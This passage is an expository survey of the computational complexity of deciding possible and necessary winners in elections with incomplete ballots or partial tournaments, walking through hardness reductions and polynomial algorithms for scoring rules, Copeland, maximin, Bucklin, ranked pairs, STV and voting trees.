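| Two or more above | 2-approval | Multicolored Clique |
| Two or more above, steep values | (3, 1, 0, ..., 0) | Exact cover |
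| One above, one below, unequal drops | (3, 1, ..., 1, 0) | Exact cover |
| One above, one below, equal drops | (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | Left open in 2009 |

Betzler and Dorn describe the hardness of 2-approval as surprising. Voters name two favourites instead of one, and the problem goes from easy to NP-complete. Rules of this type are common in practice, for example when a club elects a five-member board and each voter may give one point to each of five candidates.

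Xia and Conitzer later gave a different proof for k-approval with any fixed k of at least 2. They started from satisfiability for formulas made of clauses, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions, such as "p is true" or "q is false", to hold. For 2-approval, every condition has its own candidate, and that candidate has a copy for each clause. If c is to win, each of these candidates, including the copies, can get at most one point from the partial votes. For each variable, a ballot with c on top gives its second place to one of the two opposite conditions, which then counts as not holding. Further ballots force every copy of that condition to take its one point too. Each clause also has a ballot whose second place must go to a copy of one of its three conditions. Only conditions that hold have copies that can still take a point, so c can win exactly when the whole formula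 can be made true.

### The vector (2, 1, ..., 1, 0)

The last open case is the rule whose scoring vector is the sum of the vectors for plurality and veto, the two easy rules. Each voter adds a point to their favourite candidate and subtracts one from their least favourite.

Under (3, 1, ..., 1, 0), a candidate loses two points by moving from first place to the middle but only one by moving from the middle to last place. Betzler and Dorn's proofs for vectors like this one depend on that difference. Under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), the candidate loses one point in either move, so a first place and a last place together give the same score as two middle places.

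Baumeister and Rothe used this balance in a reduction from Hitting Set, the problem of deciding whether some choice of at most k elements includes at least one from every set on a list. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} and k = 2, the elements 2 and 3 are enough.

Each element i has a candidate xᵢ, who must come last on at least one ballot for c to win. Each of the k selection ballots puts one of these candidates last, which selects that candidate's element. If element i is not selected, xᵢ must come last on another ballot, called the starting ballot for i. If i is selected, a different candidate can come last on its starting ballot.

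For every element i and every set j there are three more candidates: a token, which can afford one first place, and two carriers, Y and Z, each of which must come last once for every time it comes first. They appear on two ballots, and what happens there depends on the starting ballot:

| Ballot | Element i selected | Element i not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ballot | Y last | xᵢ last |
| First ballot for set 1 | Y first, Z last | Z first, Y in the middle |
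| Second ballot for set 1 | Z first, next Y last | Token first, Z last |
| Effect on the token for set 1 | Can still come first elsewhere | Has used up its first place |

In the right-hand column, every step is forced. Y has not come last anywhere, so it cannot come first, and Z must come first instead. Z must then come last on the next ballot, which pushes the token into first place. The "next Y" is the carrier for set 2. It comes last in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand one, so the same pattern repeats for set 2 and all later sets.

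Finally, each set has a ballot on which the token of one of its elements must come first. Only the tokens of selected elements can come first without preventing candidate c from winning. Candidate c can therefore win exactly when some selection of at most k elements includes a member of every set.

The construction is large for such a small vector. It turns the example with four elements and three sets into an election with 42 candidates and 33 partial votes, not counting the complete votes.

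Baumeister and Rothe point out that the result also makes swap bribery NP-hard under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), because the possible-winner problem is a special case of it. In swap bribery, someone pays voters to exchange neighbouring candidates on their ballots, at prices that depend on the voter and the two candidates.

### A proof from a single problem

By this point the proof of the theorem was spread across several papers and relied on a handful of hard problems. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (Chakraborty and Kolaitis, 2020) replaced it with a self-contained proof that uses only one, 3-Dimensional Matching. The input to this problem is three sets X, Y and Z with q elements each, and a list of triples that contain one element from each set. The question is whether some q of the triples together contain every element exactly once. The new proof also covers a narrower type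 of ballot, on which each voter ranks some of the candidates and says nothing about the rest.

In their argument for 2-approval, each triple (x, y, z) becomes a ballot that ranks x first, y second and everyone else below them, except for z and a helper d, who may go anywhere. Before z and d are placed, x and y have the ballot's two points. With these points counted, the complete votes ensure that every candidate in X and Y is one point ahead of c, every candidate in Z is one point behind, and d is q points behind.

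1. Each of the q candidates in X has to lose a point. Since x is above y, x loses its point only if z and d both move into the top two places.
2. The helper d can afford to gain only q points, so this happens on exactly q ballots, once for each candidate in X.
3. Each candidate in Z can gain only one point, so these q ballots involve q different candidates from Z.
4. Neither d nor any candidate in Z can now gain a point anywhere else. The candidates in Y must therefore lose their extra points on the same q ballots, which means that they are all different too.

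The q ballots thus pick out q triples with no element in common. If q = 2 and we choose the triples (x₁, y₁, z₁) and (x₂, y₁, z₂), for example, then y₁ loses two points, y₂ loses none, and y₂ beats c. The second point on a ballot makes such a difference because taking a point from x means replacing both names at the top, so a single decision affects four candidates at once. For k-approval with a larger k, other candidates fill the top k − 2 places and the rest of the argument stays the same.

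Chakraborty and Kolaitis divide the remaining rules by whether the number of different values in the vector eventually stays constant or keeps growing. The vector (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) has three values however many candidates there are, so it no longer needs separate treatment. For this rule, the ballot for (x, y, z) puts y at the top, z at the bottom and everyone else in between, except x, who may go anywhere. At the start, x is first and z is last. Each candidate in X is two points ahead of c, and each candidate in Y and Z is one point behind c.

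Whenever x leaves first place, y moves into it and gains a point. Each candidate in Y may gain only one point, so this can happen on at most q ballots. The q candidates in X must lose 2q points altogether, and x loses two points on a ballot only by dropping to last place. So x must drop to last place on exactly q ballots, once for each candidate in X. Each time, z moves out of last place and gains the only point it is allowed. Once again, no two of the q triples share an element. This argument replaces the whole row of dominoes.

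Reducing from 3-Dimensional Matching also removes the difficulty with unequal drops. Every element belongs to X, Y or Z, so the ballots can always list a triple's elements in that order, whereas in exact cover an element can be first in one triple and second in another. When the movable candidate drops below the three elements, a given element therefore gains the same number of points on every such ballot, even if the drops in the vector are all different. The reduction needs only one vote per triple and no guards to keep three votes consistent.

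## What happens under voting rules other than scoring rules?

Finding possible winners is hard under most scoring rules, but finding necessary winners is easy under all of them. Under other common rules, finding possible winners is also hard, and under several of these, so is finding necessary winners. Xia and Conitzer proved the results in the table, except those for STV, which they took from 1991 work by Bartholdi and Orlin.

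| Rule | Is c a possible winner? | Is c a necessary winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P |
| Bucklin | NP-complete | P |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Voting trees (fixed, balanced bracket) | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff, c must win alone | NP-complete | P |
| Plurality with runoff, c may share the win | P | coNP-complete |
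| STV | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Plurality with runoff is the only rule for which the answer depends on whether c may share first place. Under STV, the problem is hard even when only one vote is missing and all the others are complete. The result for voting trees also covers unbalanced trees, as long as enough candidates meet in pairs at the start, but it does not cover trees that bring in one new candidate per round.

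### How one ballot changes several margins

The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst margin is highest. To prove that possible winners are hard to find under this rule, Xia and Conitzer again reduce from exact cover by 3-sets. We can reuse the example from the Borda proof, which has the elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4}. Its only exact cover consists of the first two triples.

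The candidates are the six elements, c, and two others called w and z. Each triple becomes one partial vote. For example, the vote for {1, 2, 3} ranks 1, 2, 3, c, 4, 5, 6 and z in that order. It places w above 4, 5, 6 and z but leaves open where w stands relative to 1, 2, 3 and c. Because 1, 2 and 3 are above c, any completion that ranks c above w also ranks all three of them above w.

The complete votes set the starting margins. With w first on all three partial votes, the totals are as follows:

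- w leads c by 5 and every element by 5.
- z leads w by 7, and element 1 leads z by 7.
- z leads c by 1.
- Every other contest has a margin of 1 in one direction or the other.

No completion can change the two margins of 7, so w and z cannot win. Candidate c and all six elements start with a worst margin of −5, against w. Each time one of them overtakes w on a ballot, its margin against w improves by 2. The partial votes also fix c's defeat by z, so c's worst margin cannot be better than −1.

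| Triples on whose ballots c overtakes w | Worst margin of c | Worst margins of the elements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 for all | c ties with all six |
| {1, 2, 3} | −3 | −3 for 1, 2, 3; −5 for the rest | c ties with 1, 2 and 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} | −1 | −1 for 2, 3; −3 for 1, 4; −5 for 5, 6 | c ties with 2 and 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | −1 | −3 for all | c wins alone |
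| All three | −1 | −1 for 2, 3, 4; −3 for 1, 5, 6 | c ties with 2, 3 and 4 |

The table assumes that w stays first on the other ballots. Moving w down without letting c past would only help the elements.

Candidate c wins alone only if it overtakes w on two ballots whose triples do not overlap and so form an exact cover. In larger elections, w starts further ahead of c, so c must overtake it on |E|/3 ballots, where |E| is the number of elements. If c does so on fewer ballots, any element that has overtaken w along with c is at least level with c. If c does so on more, some element overtakes w twice and catches up. A small change to the starting margins handles the case where c may share first place.

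The remaining step is to find complete votes that produce these margins. Scoring rules required whole blocks of rotated ballots, but two ballots are enough to change a single margin. With candidates x, y, a, b and d, the ballots xyabd and dbaxy both rank x above y and rank every other pair in opposite orders. Together they raise the margin of x over y by 2 and leave all other margins unchanged. McGarvey showed in 1953 that repeating this step can produce any set of margins that are all odd or all even. Xia and Conitzer use his result in their proofs for maximin, ranked pairs, voting trees and plurality with runoff.

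The proof for Bucklin links c to the elements in a similar way. Candidate c can reach the top places of a ballot only if the three elements of a triple move up ahead of it, and if any element moves up twice, c cannot be the only winner.

### When a ballot has a best completion

Under maximin, as under scoring rules, we can work through the ballots one at a time to find a completion in which a rival w finishes ahead of c.

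Xia and Conitzer's algorithm considers every pair of a rival w and a candidate z who might be c's most difficult opponent. For each pair, it looks for a completion in which w has more supporters against each opponent than c has against z. With 20 candidates, there are 19 × 19 = 361 pairs, since w and z may be the same candidate.

On each ballot, the algorithm puts z above c if the partial vote allows it, and then raises w as far as possible. These two aims can conflict. Suppose a voter ranking c, w, z and d has specified only that c is above w. The best ranking for w is cwzd, which puts it above both z and d. If z has to be above c, the best ranking is zcwd, and w is no longer above z. But w then loses at most one supporter against any opponent, while c loses one supporter against z. Since w's support against each opponent does not fall relative to c's support against z, zcwd is at least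 as good as cwzd for the algorithm's purpose, whatever happens on the other ballots.

Under Bucklin, candidate c loses to w if, for some k, more than half of the voters rank w in their top k and at most half rank c there. On ballots that do not rank c above w, the algorithm works as it does for scoring rules. On some of the others, both candidates can be in the top k or both can be outside it. The algorithm must therefore also choose how many of these ballots have both in the top k. It doesn't matter which ones, because each adds one to both counts. For example, suppose there are nine voters, w is already in the top k on three ballots and c on two, and four ballots can still have either both candidates in the top k or neither. Putting both in the top k on exactly two of the four gives w a majority of five and leaves c with four.

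Under Copeland, it matters which ballots we choose. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of pairwise contests it wins, so a ballot affects the score only if it helps change the result of a contest, and that depends on the other ballots. Xia and Conitzer build an election in which c and a rival w are tied for first, well ahead of everyone else. Candidate w can win another contest only by reversing its defeat by d, which requires overtaking d on as many ballots as there are triples in an exact cover.

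Each partial vote ranks c above w, and d above the three elements of a triple. A completion that puts w above d therefore also puts c above those three elements. Every element starts with a lead of 3 over c. If c is moved above an element in one vote, the element still wins their contest by 1. If this happens in two votes, c wins the contest and again at least ties with w. So w can finish ahead of c only if the triples in the votes that put w above d do not overlap. The election has a completion in which c does not finish first, even in a tie, exactly when an exact cover exists, so the necessary-winner problem is coNP-complete. In such a completion w is the only winner, so the possible-winner problem is NP-complete by the same construction.

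The proofs for voting trees and ranked pairs also depend on a contest between two candidates. In the voting tree, c wins unless w reaches the final. To get there, w must beat d in the first round, and every element must lose its first-round contest against its partner, because any element that survives would later block w. Each ballot that puts w above d also puts three elements above their partners. The partners start with a lead of 3, so an element survives if two such ballots put it above its partner.

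Under ranked pairs, c has such large leads over the elements and over a candidate a that the rule ranks c above all of them early. If it then ranks a or any element above w, c is also above w and wins. To keep a from going above w, enough ballots must rank another candidate, b, above a. Each of these ballots also ranks a triple's elements above w. If two of them raise the same element, its lead over w equals w's lead over c, and some way of breaking that tie makes c the winner.

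### Why ties matter in a runoff

Suppose that under plurality with runoff, three voters rank c first, two vote abc and two vote bca. Candidates a and b tie for the second spot in the runoff. In the runoff, c would beat a by five votes to two but lose to b by four to three. A candidate counts as a winner if at least one way of breaking the tie elects them, so b and c are co-winners and neither is the sole winner.

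To be a possible co-winner, c needs only one opponent it can beat. The algorithm tries every opponent d and every pair of first-place totals for c and d. For each combination, it builds a flow network like the one for plurality, in which no other candidate may get more first places than either c or d. One extra arc limits the number of ballots that rank d first even though they could have ranked c above d, so that d ends up above c on at most half of all ballots. With 10 candidates and 100 voters, the algorithm builds fewer than 100,000 networks.

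To win alone, c must beat every candidate who could reach the runoff under some way of breaking ties. Xia and Conitzer use this in an election where each triple has its own candidate and c is certain to reach the runoff. Two other candidates, d and e, would beat c in the runoff, so the triples' candidates have to take first places away from them. Each triple's candidate can do this in two ways. It can come first on the ballots of its three elements, in which case it ties for second place and then loses to c. Or it can come first on two ballots of its own, in which case it would beat c but falls one first place short of the runoff. So c can win alone only if |E|/3 of these candidates take three element ballots each, and their triples then form an exact cover.

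The possible-winner problem is therefore NP-complete if c must win alone and in P if c may share the win. One sentence in the introduction to Xia and Conitzer's paper swaps these two results, but their theorems and summary table give them as stated here.

For necessary winners, the co-winner version is the hard one, and deciding whether c is certain to win alone is easy. c is certain to win alone exactly when no rival can be a co-winner, so we can run the possible co-winner test on each rival. To show that c is not a necessary co-winner, we need a completion in which c loses the runoff no matter how ties are broken. This again places a condition on every candidate tied for second place, and the problem is coNP-complete.

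Under STV and ranked pairs, ties can make it hard to find the winner even when every ballot is complete. Brill and Fischer proved in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (2012) that computing the winners is NP-complete under the original version of ranked pairs, which elects every candidate who wins under some way of breaking ties. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) notes that the corresponding problem for STV is also NP-hard, but that STV is easy to count if the tie-breaking order is fixed in advance. Fixing the order also makes the ranked pairs winner easy to compute. So part of the difficulty the table shows for these two rules can come from ties rather than missing preferences.

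### When results are missing instead of ballots

The possible-winner problem also arises when the input is match results instead of rankings, as in a sports league where some matches have been played and each remaining match can go either way regardless of the others. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2015) study this version in *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments*. A **tournament** records a result for every pair of candidates, and a **partial tournament** leaves some results open. In a weighted tournament, each contest consists of n votes, some of which may be missing. A completion here fills in the missing results or votes.

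| Rule | Possible winner, incomplete ballots | Possible winner, missing results | Necessary winner, incomplete ballots | Necessary winner, missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | NP-complete | P | coNP-complete | P |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P | P | P |
| Borda | NP-complete | P | P | P |
| Voting trees (fixed, balanced) | NP-complete | P | coNP-complete | P |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

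A diagram by Aziz and colleagues shows the difference with three voters. One votes acb, one votes bca, and the third has said only that a is above c. Candidate a beats c by two votes to one, and the third voter decides the other two contests. If we treat those two results as independent, c can beat b while b beats a. Every candidate then wins one contest, so c is a Copeland co-winner. But this would require the third voter to rank a above c, c above b and b above a, which is impossible. Under each of the three rankings this voter could have, either a or b wins both its contests, so c cannot win.

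The hardness proofs rely on this restriction. In the maximin election, c could gain a vote against w only by giving three elements a vote as well. If the votes in each contest were independent, c could take all the missing votes against w without giving the elements any more votes.

The flow network that solves plurality also solves Copeland. We let c win all its open contests, which gives c its highest possible score. We then treat each open contest between two rivals as a ballot that gives one point to either of them, and require that no rival ends up with more points than c. The same method works for Borda if we define a candidate's score as the total number of votes it receives in all its contests, except that a contest may have several votes left to distribute.

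For maximin, Aziz and colleagues reduce the problem to matching. Again c takes all the missing votes in its own contests. Let s be the number of supporters c then has in its worst contest. If s is at least n/2, no rival can have more than half of the votes against c, so c wins or ties for the win. If s is smaller, every rival needs a contest in which it has at most s supporters. No contest can meet this condition for both participants, because their votes add up to n and s is less than n/2. So c is a possible winner exactly when each rival can be assigned a different contest in which it can have at most s supporters, and standard matching algorithms decide this in polynomial time.

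In a voting tree with a fixed bracket, one can find the possible winners of each part of the bracket by working up from the first round. Two parts that share no candidates also share no contests, so any possible winner of one can meet any possible winner of the other.

The uncovered set elects every candidate who, for each rival, either beats that rival or beats somebody who does. To test whether a candidate c can win, Aziz and colleagues let c win all its open contests, then let everyone c beats win theirs against the remaining candidates. Candidate c is a possible winner exactly when these results put c in the uncovered set. For this rule, deciding whether a given group can be the exact set of winners is much harder (NP-complete), although the same problem is in P for Copeland, Borda and maximin.

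The possible-winner problem stays hard for ranked pairs because the rule itself builds a ranking, which, like a ballot, cannot contain a cycle. Aziz and colleagues prove this with a reduction from satisfiability. They fix the tie-breaking order in advance, so the hardness does not come from ties. For c to win, the rule has to place c above one candidate for each clause of the formula, which it does only through a chain that includes one of the clause's conditions, such as "p is true". The missing votes can complete the chains that run through "p is true" or those that run through "p is false", but not both, because together they would form a cycle, and ranked pairs skips any pair that closes a cycle.

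The easy algorithms are also useful when the ballots themselves are incomplete. Every completion of the ballots gives a completion of the head-to-head results, but some completions of the results match no completion of the ballots. Filling in the missing results independently can therefore add false possible winners and miss some necessary winners, but it never misses a possible winner or adds a false necessary winner.

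### Explaining why a candidate cannot win

A single completion in which c wins is enough to show that c can still win. If c cannot win, reporting that a search found no such completion tells the candidate's supporters very little. To explain why a candidate cannot win, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, describe exactly which patterns of results rule her out under six rules, including Copeland, Borda, maximin and the uncovered set. They call her a **necessary loser** if she loses in every completion of a partial tournament, which is the same as not being a possible winner.

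Under Copeland, a candidate can be certain to lose even when no particular rival is certain to finish ahead of it. Suppose there are five candidates and four of the ten pairwise results are known: a has beaten c and d, and b has beaten c and e. Candidate c can win at most two contests. Both a and b already have two wins, and whichever of them wins their contest will have at least three, so c loses in all 64 ways of filling in the other six results.

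This argument works for Borda and Copeland in general. The mathematician B. L. Schwartz found it in 1966 while studying when a sports team is out of the running, and Contet and colleagues restate it in terms of averages. Let K be a group of k candidates without c, and let m be the number of candidates. The contests within K give its members n(k − 1)/2 votes each on average, however they turn out. Candidate c is a necessary loser exactly when, for some group K,

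n(k − 1)/2 + (votes that K already has against outsiders)/k > n(m − 1) − (votes already cast against c).

The left side is the lowest average score the group can have, and the right side is the highest score c can reach. In the example, n = 1 and K consists of a and b, so the left side is 1/2 + 4/2 = 2.5 and the right side is 4 − 2 = 2.

For maximin, the explanation comes from the matching problem. Candidate c loses if some group of rivals has too few contests that could hold each of them to c's best possible score. Suppose there are five voters and four already prefer some rival to c, so c has at most one supporter in its worst contest. Suppose also that a and b each have two supporters against every candidate besides these two. Only the contest between a and b could then hold either of them to one supporter, and it can do this for only one of them.

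Contet and colleagues use these patterns to explain why a candidate lost a finished election. They look for the smallest part of the complete results that makes the candidate a necessary loser. Under Copeland, m results are always enough, so in an election with 20 candidates, at most 20 of the 190 head-to-head results are needed. If the candidate lost more than half of her contests, 10 defeats are enough, because some candidate always wins at least half. For maximin and the uncovered set, the smallest explanation can be found in polynomial time. Contet and colleagues only conjecture that this is also true for Borda and Copeland.

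They justify the work with research on procedural fairness, which has found that explanations matter most to people who are disappointed by a decision. They call for experiments on the open question of whether voters prefer the shortest explanation.

An explanation of this kind remains valid when the results come from incomplete ballots, but one may not exist. In the three-voter election, c cannot win under Copeland, although the head-to-head results alone would allow c to tie for first place. The third voter's preferences must form a ranking, which rules c out, but a list of head-to-head results does not record that requirement.

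## Which features of an election make the problem hard?

The hardness proofs use elections with many candidates and many partial votes. Real elections may have only three candidates, a few voters or a single gap per ballot. Some of these limits make the possible-winner problem easy, while others leave it almost as hard.

### The number of candidates

When all votes count equally and the number of candidates is fixed, the problem is in P because a computer can check every possible tally of rankings. Walsh (2007) gives this argument in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*.

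An election can have far fewer tallies than completions. Suppose 60 voters in an election with three candidates have said only that they prefer a to b. Each must have the ranking abc, acb or cab, which gives 3⁶⁰ completions, more than 10²⁸. But there are only 62 × 61 / 2 = 1,891 tallies, one for each way to divide 60 voters among three rankings.

For other ballots, the algorithm takes the voters one at a time and keeps a list of all the tallies they can have produced so far. Each new ballot adds one voter to any of the rankings it allows. At the end, the algorithm applies the voting rule to every tally on the list. With 100 voters, the list can reach these lengths:

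| Candidates | Rankings | Largest number of tallies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | About 97 million |
| 4 | 24 | About 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 120 | About 2 × 10⁶⁴ |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | About 10⁴⁹⁸ |

The method is already impractical with four candidates. For n voters, the number of tallies grows like n⁵ with three candidates, n²³ with four and n³⁶²⁸⁷⁹⁹ with ten.

### The weights of the votes

In shareholder meetings and some assemblies, votes have different weights. Checking tallies is then no longer enough, and the possible-winner problem can be NP-complete with only three candidates. Walsh lists Borda, veto, STV and plurality with runoff as such rules. For Copeland and maximin, he lists the problem as NP-complete with four or more candidates.

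The proofs use number partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum. Veto shows the connection most directly. Suppose voters with a total weight of 9 have put c last, and four blank ballots have weights 3, 4, 5 and 6. Candidate c can share the win only if a and b each get last places with a total weight of at least 9. The blank ballots have a total weight of 18, so they must split evenly, which they can do as 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. If the blank ballots instead have weights 3, 4, 5 and 8, and voters with a total weight of 10 have put c last, no even split exists and c cannot win.

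Under plurality, blank ballots cause no such difficulty, because all of them can be filled in with c first. But if the four voters have ranked c last and left the order of a and b open, each of their first places must go to a or b. If c has first-place votes with a total weight of 9, it can tie for the win only if the four voters' weights split evenly between a and b.

Voting trees also become harder when ballots are partial instead of blank. *Winner determination in voting trees with incomplete preferences and weighted votes* (Lang, Pini and colleagues, 2011) considers a tree in which a meets b and the winner meets c. With weighted blank ballots, this problem is in P. The hardness proof for partial ballots reduces from the partition problem. Every incomplete ballot ranks a above c and leaves b's position open, and its weight is twice one of the numbers to be partitioned.

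The complete votes ensure that a would beat c by 1, so c can win only if b eliminates a and then loses to c. Before the incomplete ballots are added, b leads a by 1 and c leads b by 1. At least half of the incomplete weight must therefore rank b above a, and at least half must rank c above b. No incomplete ballot can do both, because every one ranks a above c. Candidate c can therefore win only if the incomplete ballots can be divided into two groups of equal weight.

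For the same kind of tree, the necessary-winner problem is in P with three candidates and coNP-complete with four or more.

These proofs need large weights. When the numbers are small, a computer can solve number partition quickly by keeping a list of the sums it can reach. The same approach works for weighted votes when the number of candidates is fixed. But a weight of a billion takes only ten digits to write, and the list of sums may then have a billion entries.

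Walsh also uses weights to study elections in which every vote counts equally but the organiser knows only how probable the votes are. A voter with weight 5 can stand for five voters who are certain to vote alike. So if finding possible winners is NP-complete with weights, it is also hard, without weights, to decide whether a candidate's chance of winning is above a given level, such as zero.

### The number of undetermined pairs per vote

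Xia and Conitzer proved that the possible-winner problem is NP-complete under Borda and k-approval even if no vote has more than four undetermined pairs. In the Borda proof based on exact cover, candidate w can move past only x and three elements, so each partial vote has four undetermined pairs and five completions.

Dey and Misra (2017), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information That Makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, looked for the exact number of undetermined pairs per vote at which the problem becomes hard. Their results cover all the common scoring rules. The table gives the largest number for which the problem is in P and the smallest for which it is NP-complete, where m is the number of candidates.

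| Rule | In P up to | NP-complete from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules with unequal drops, such as (3, 1, 0, ..., 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland, a tie worth a third of a point | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland, a tie worth 0, half a point or 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Borda | 1 | 2 |
| Maximin | 1 | 2 |
| Bucklin | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 1, 0, ..., 0) | 2 | 3 |
| k-approval with k ≥ 2, or veto with two or more vetoes per voter | 3 | 4 |
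| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | m − 2 | m − 1 |
| Plurality and veto | Any number | Never |

Earlier proofs had needed up to eight undetermined pairs per vote for Copeland, four for maximin and 16 for Bucklin.

**Borda.** If x and y are the only undetermined pair on a ballot, they must be neighbours, because any candidate between them would settle their order. Whichever is ranked higher gets one extra point, and a flow network can distribute these points across the ballots. Betzler, Hemmann and Niedermeier (2009) had already shown, in *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Determining Possible Winners Given Incomplete Votes*, that this method works for any number of undetermined pairs per ballot as long as no two pairs share a candidate, which allows up to five pairs on a ballot with ten candidates.

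Two undecided pairs per ballot are enough to make the problem hard, if the pairs share a candidate. Dey and Misra prove this by another reduction from 3-Dimensional Matching, in which q triples must cover every element of the sets X, Y and Z exactly once. In one version of the argument, the ballot for a triple (x, y, z) ranks x directly above y, and z can go above, between or below them. The complete votes set the scores so that, when z is above x and y in every triple's ballot, each candidate in Z is two points ahead of c and each candidate in X and Y is one point behind c.

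1. The candidates in Z must lose at least 2q points in total. Those in X and Y can gain at most 2q, so each of them must gain exactly one.
2. A candidate in Y gains a point only if z drops below both x and y. This must happen on exactly q ballots, once for each candidate in Y.
3. On the same ballots, the candidates in X also gain their one point each. No z can therefore drop on any other ballot, so each z must lose both its points on one of these q ballots. The q triples have no element in common.

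**Unequal drops.** Under (3, 1, 0, ..., 0), a single undetermined pair per ballot is enough to make the problem hard. Dey and Misra reduce from the version of 3-SAT in which each literal appears in exactly two clauses. For each variable, one ballot has the candidates for its two literals in first and second place, in either order. The complete votes are chosen so that whichever candidate comes first ties with c and the other is two points behind.

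Each clause has a candidate who starts one point ahead of c and appears on three ballots. On each of these ballots, the clause's candidate and the candidate for one of its conditions take second and third place, in either order. To lose the extra point, the clause's candidate must drop to third place on at least one ballot, which gives the point to the condition's candidate. Only a condition's candidate who is two points behind c can take this point, and such a candidate can take one from each of its two clauses. The conditions whose candidates came second on the variables' ballots therefore make the whole formula true.

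Under k-approval, two completions of a ballot can differ in two approved candidates only if the ballot leaves open how each of those two ranks against each of their two replacements, which requires four undetermined pairs. If every ballot has at most three undetermined pairs, completions of the same ballot differ in at most one approved candidate. Each ballot then has only one point to award or withhold, so a flow network can solve the problem.

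Under the scoring rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), a candidate can come either first or last on the same ballot only if the ballot leaves open its order against all m − 1 others. If no ballot has such a candidate, the choice of who comes first never conflicts with the choice of who comes last, and a flow network can handle both.

Under the Copeland rule, Dey and Misra state that one undetermined pair per vote is enough to make the problem hard whenever a tie is worth more than zero and less than one point, but half a point is an exception. Every contest is then worth two half-points in total, and with one undetermined pair per vote the contests do not affect each other, so a flow network can distribute the undecided half-points. If a tie is worth a third of a win, as in football leagues, a tied contest is worth fewer points in total than a decided one, and this method fails.

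### The number of voters

Finding possible winners can be NP-complete even if only two people vote. Betzler and colleagues prove this for k-approval when k is part of the input and so can grow with the election. They reduce from Independent Set, the problem of deciding whether a network has t nodes with no links between them.

For example, suppose four nodes are linked in a row, 1–2–3–4, and the task is to find two that are not linked. The election has 18 candidates: c, one for each node, one for each unlinked pair of nodes, two for each linked pair, and four dummies. Each of the two voters ranks c first and approves seven candidates, so c wins alone only if no rival is approved by both.

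The first voter approves c, the dummies and two of the nodes, but has not said which two. These two nodes must therefore go unapproved on the second ballot. That ballot ranks the dummies at the bottom, which leaves seven unapproved places for the other candidates. It also ranks each node above three pair candidates, one for each other node, so if a node goes unapproved, those three do too. Two unlinked nodes share one pair candidate, so the nodes and their pair candidates take up 2 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 7 places and just fit. Two linked nodes share none, so they need eight places and do not fit.

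If k is also fixed, a computer can try every way of filling the 2k approved places in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from ballots on which a voter approves many candidates.

The possible-winner problem is already NP-complete for Bucklin with two partial and three complete votes, and for Borda with three of each. The Borda proof uses ballot positions to encode the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. Each group has its own candidate, whose positions on the three partial votes select the group's three numbers. Unlike number partition, this problem is hard even when the numbers are small, so a moderate number of candidates is enough to represent them.

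### Fixed-parameter tractability

Parameterized complexity is the study of how running time depends on a chosen feature of the input, called the parameter. A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** for a parameter k if an algorithm solves it in f(k) × nᵈ steps, where n is the input size, f is a computable function and the exponent d does not depend on k. An algorithm that takes nᵏ steps does not qualify, because its exponent depends on k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a million steps, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰.

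The counterpart of NP-hardness is **W[1]-hardness**. Independent Set is a standard W[1]-hard problem when the parameter is the number of nodes to find. Researchers prove that another problem is W[1]-hard by reducing a known W[1]-hard problem to it so that the new parameter depends only on the old one. A W[1]-hard problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless the whole class W[1] is, which most researchers doubt. Some W[1]-hard problems still have algorithms that take nᵏ steps. For k-approval with the number of votes as the parameter, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, because the problem is already NP-complete with two votes.

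Betzler and colleagues proved that the possible-winner problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates for all scoring rules, Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs. They express it as an integer linear program, a list of linear conditions on whole-number variables. For a scoring rule, the program can have one variable for each pair of a partial vote and a ranking that completes it, giving the number of voters who cast that partial vote and are assigned that ranking. Three candidates allow 19 different partial votes with 42 completions in total, so 42 variables are enough for any number of voters. The variables for each partial vote must add up to the number of voters who cast it, and no rival's score may exceed c's.

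Hendrik Lenstra proved that solving such programs is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of variables. But with ten candidates, the blank ballot alone requires 3,628,800 variables. In *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014) regard such results as useful mainly for classification and call for direct algorithms to replace them.

A more practical parameter is the total number k of undetermined pairs across all ballots. An algorithm can pick one pair, try both orders and continue until every ballot is complete. This gives at most 2ᵏ completions and works for every rule whose winner is easy to compute.

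Betzler and colleagues improve the bound to about 1.82ᵏ for Borda by settling three candidates at a time. If all three pairs among them are open, the candidates have six possible orders, whereas settling each pair separately gives 2³ = 8 cases. The cube root of 6 is about 1.82. Once no two open pairs on a ballot share a candidate, the flow network can be used to settle the remaining pairs. For 30 undetermined pairs, this reduces the number of cases from about a billion to about 63 million. But if 1,000 voters leave two pairs open each, k is 2,000 and neither method is practical.

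### Shrinking the election

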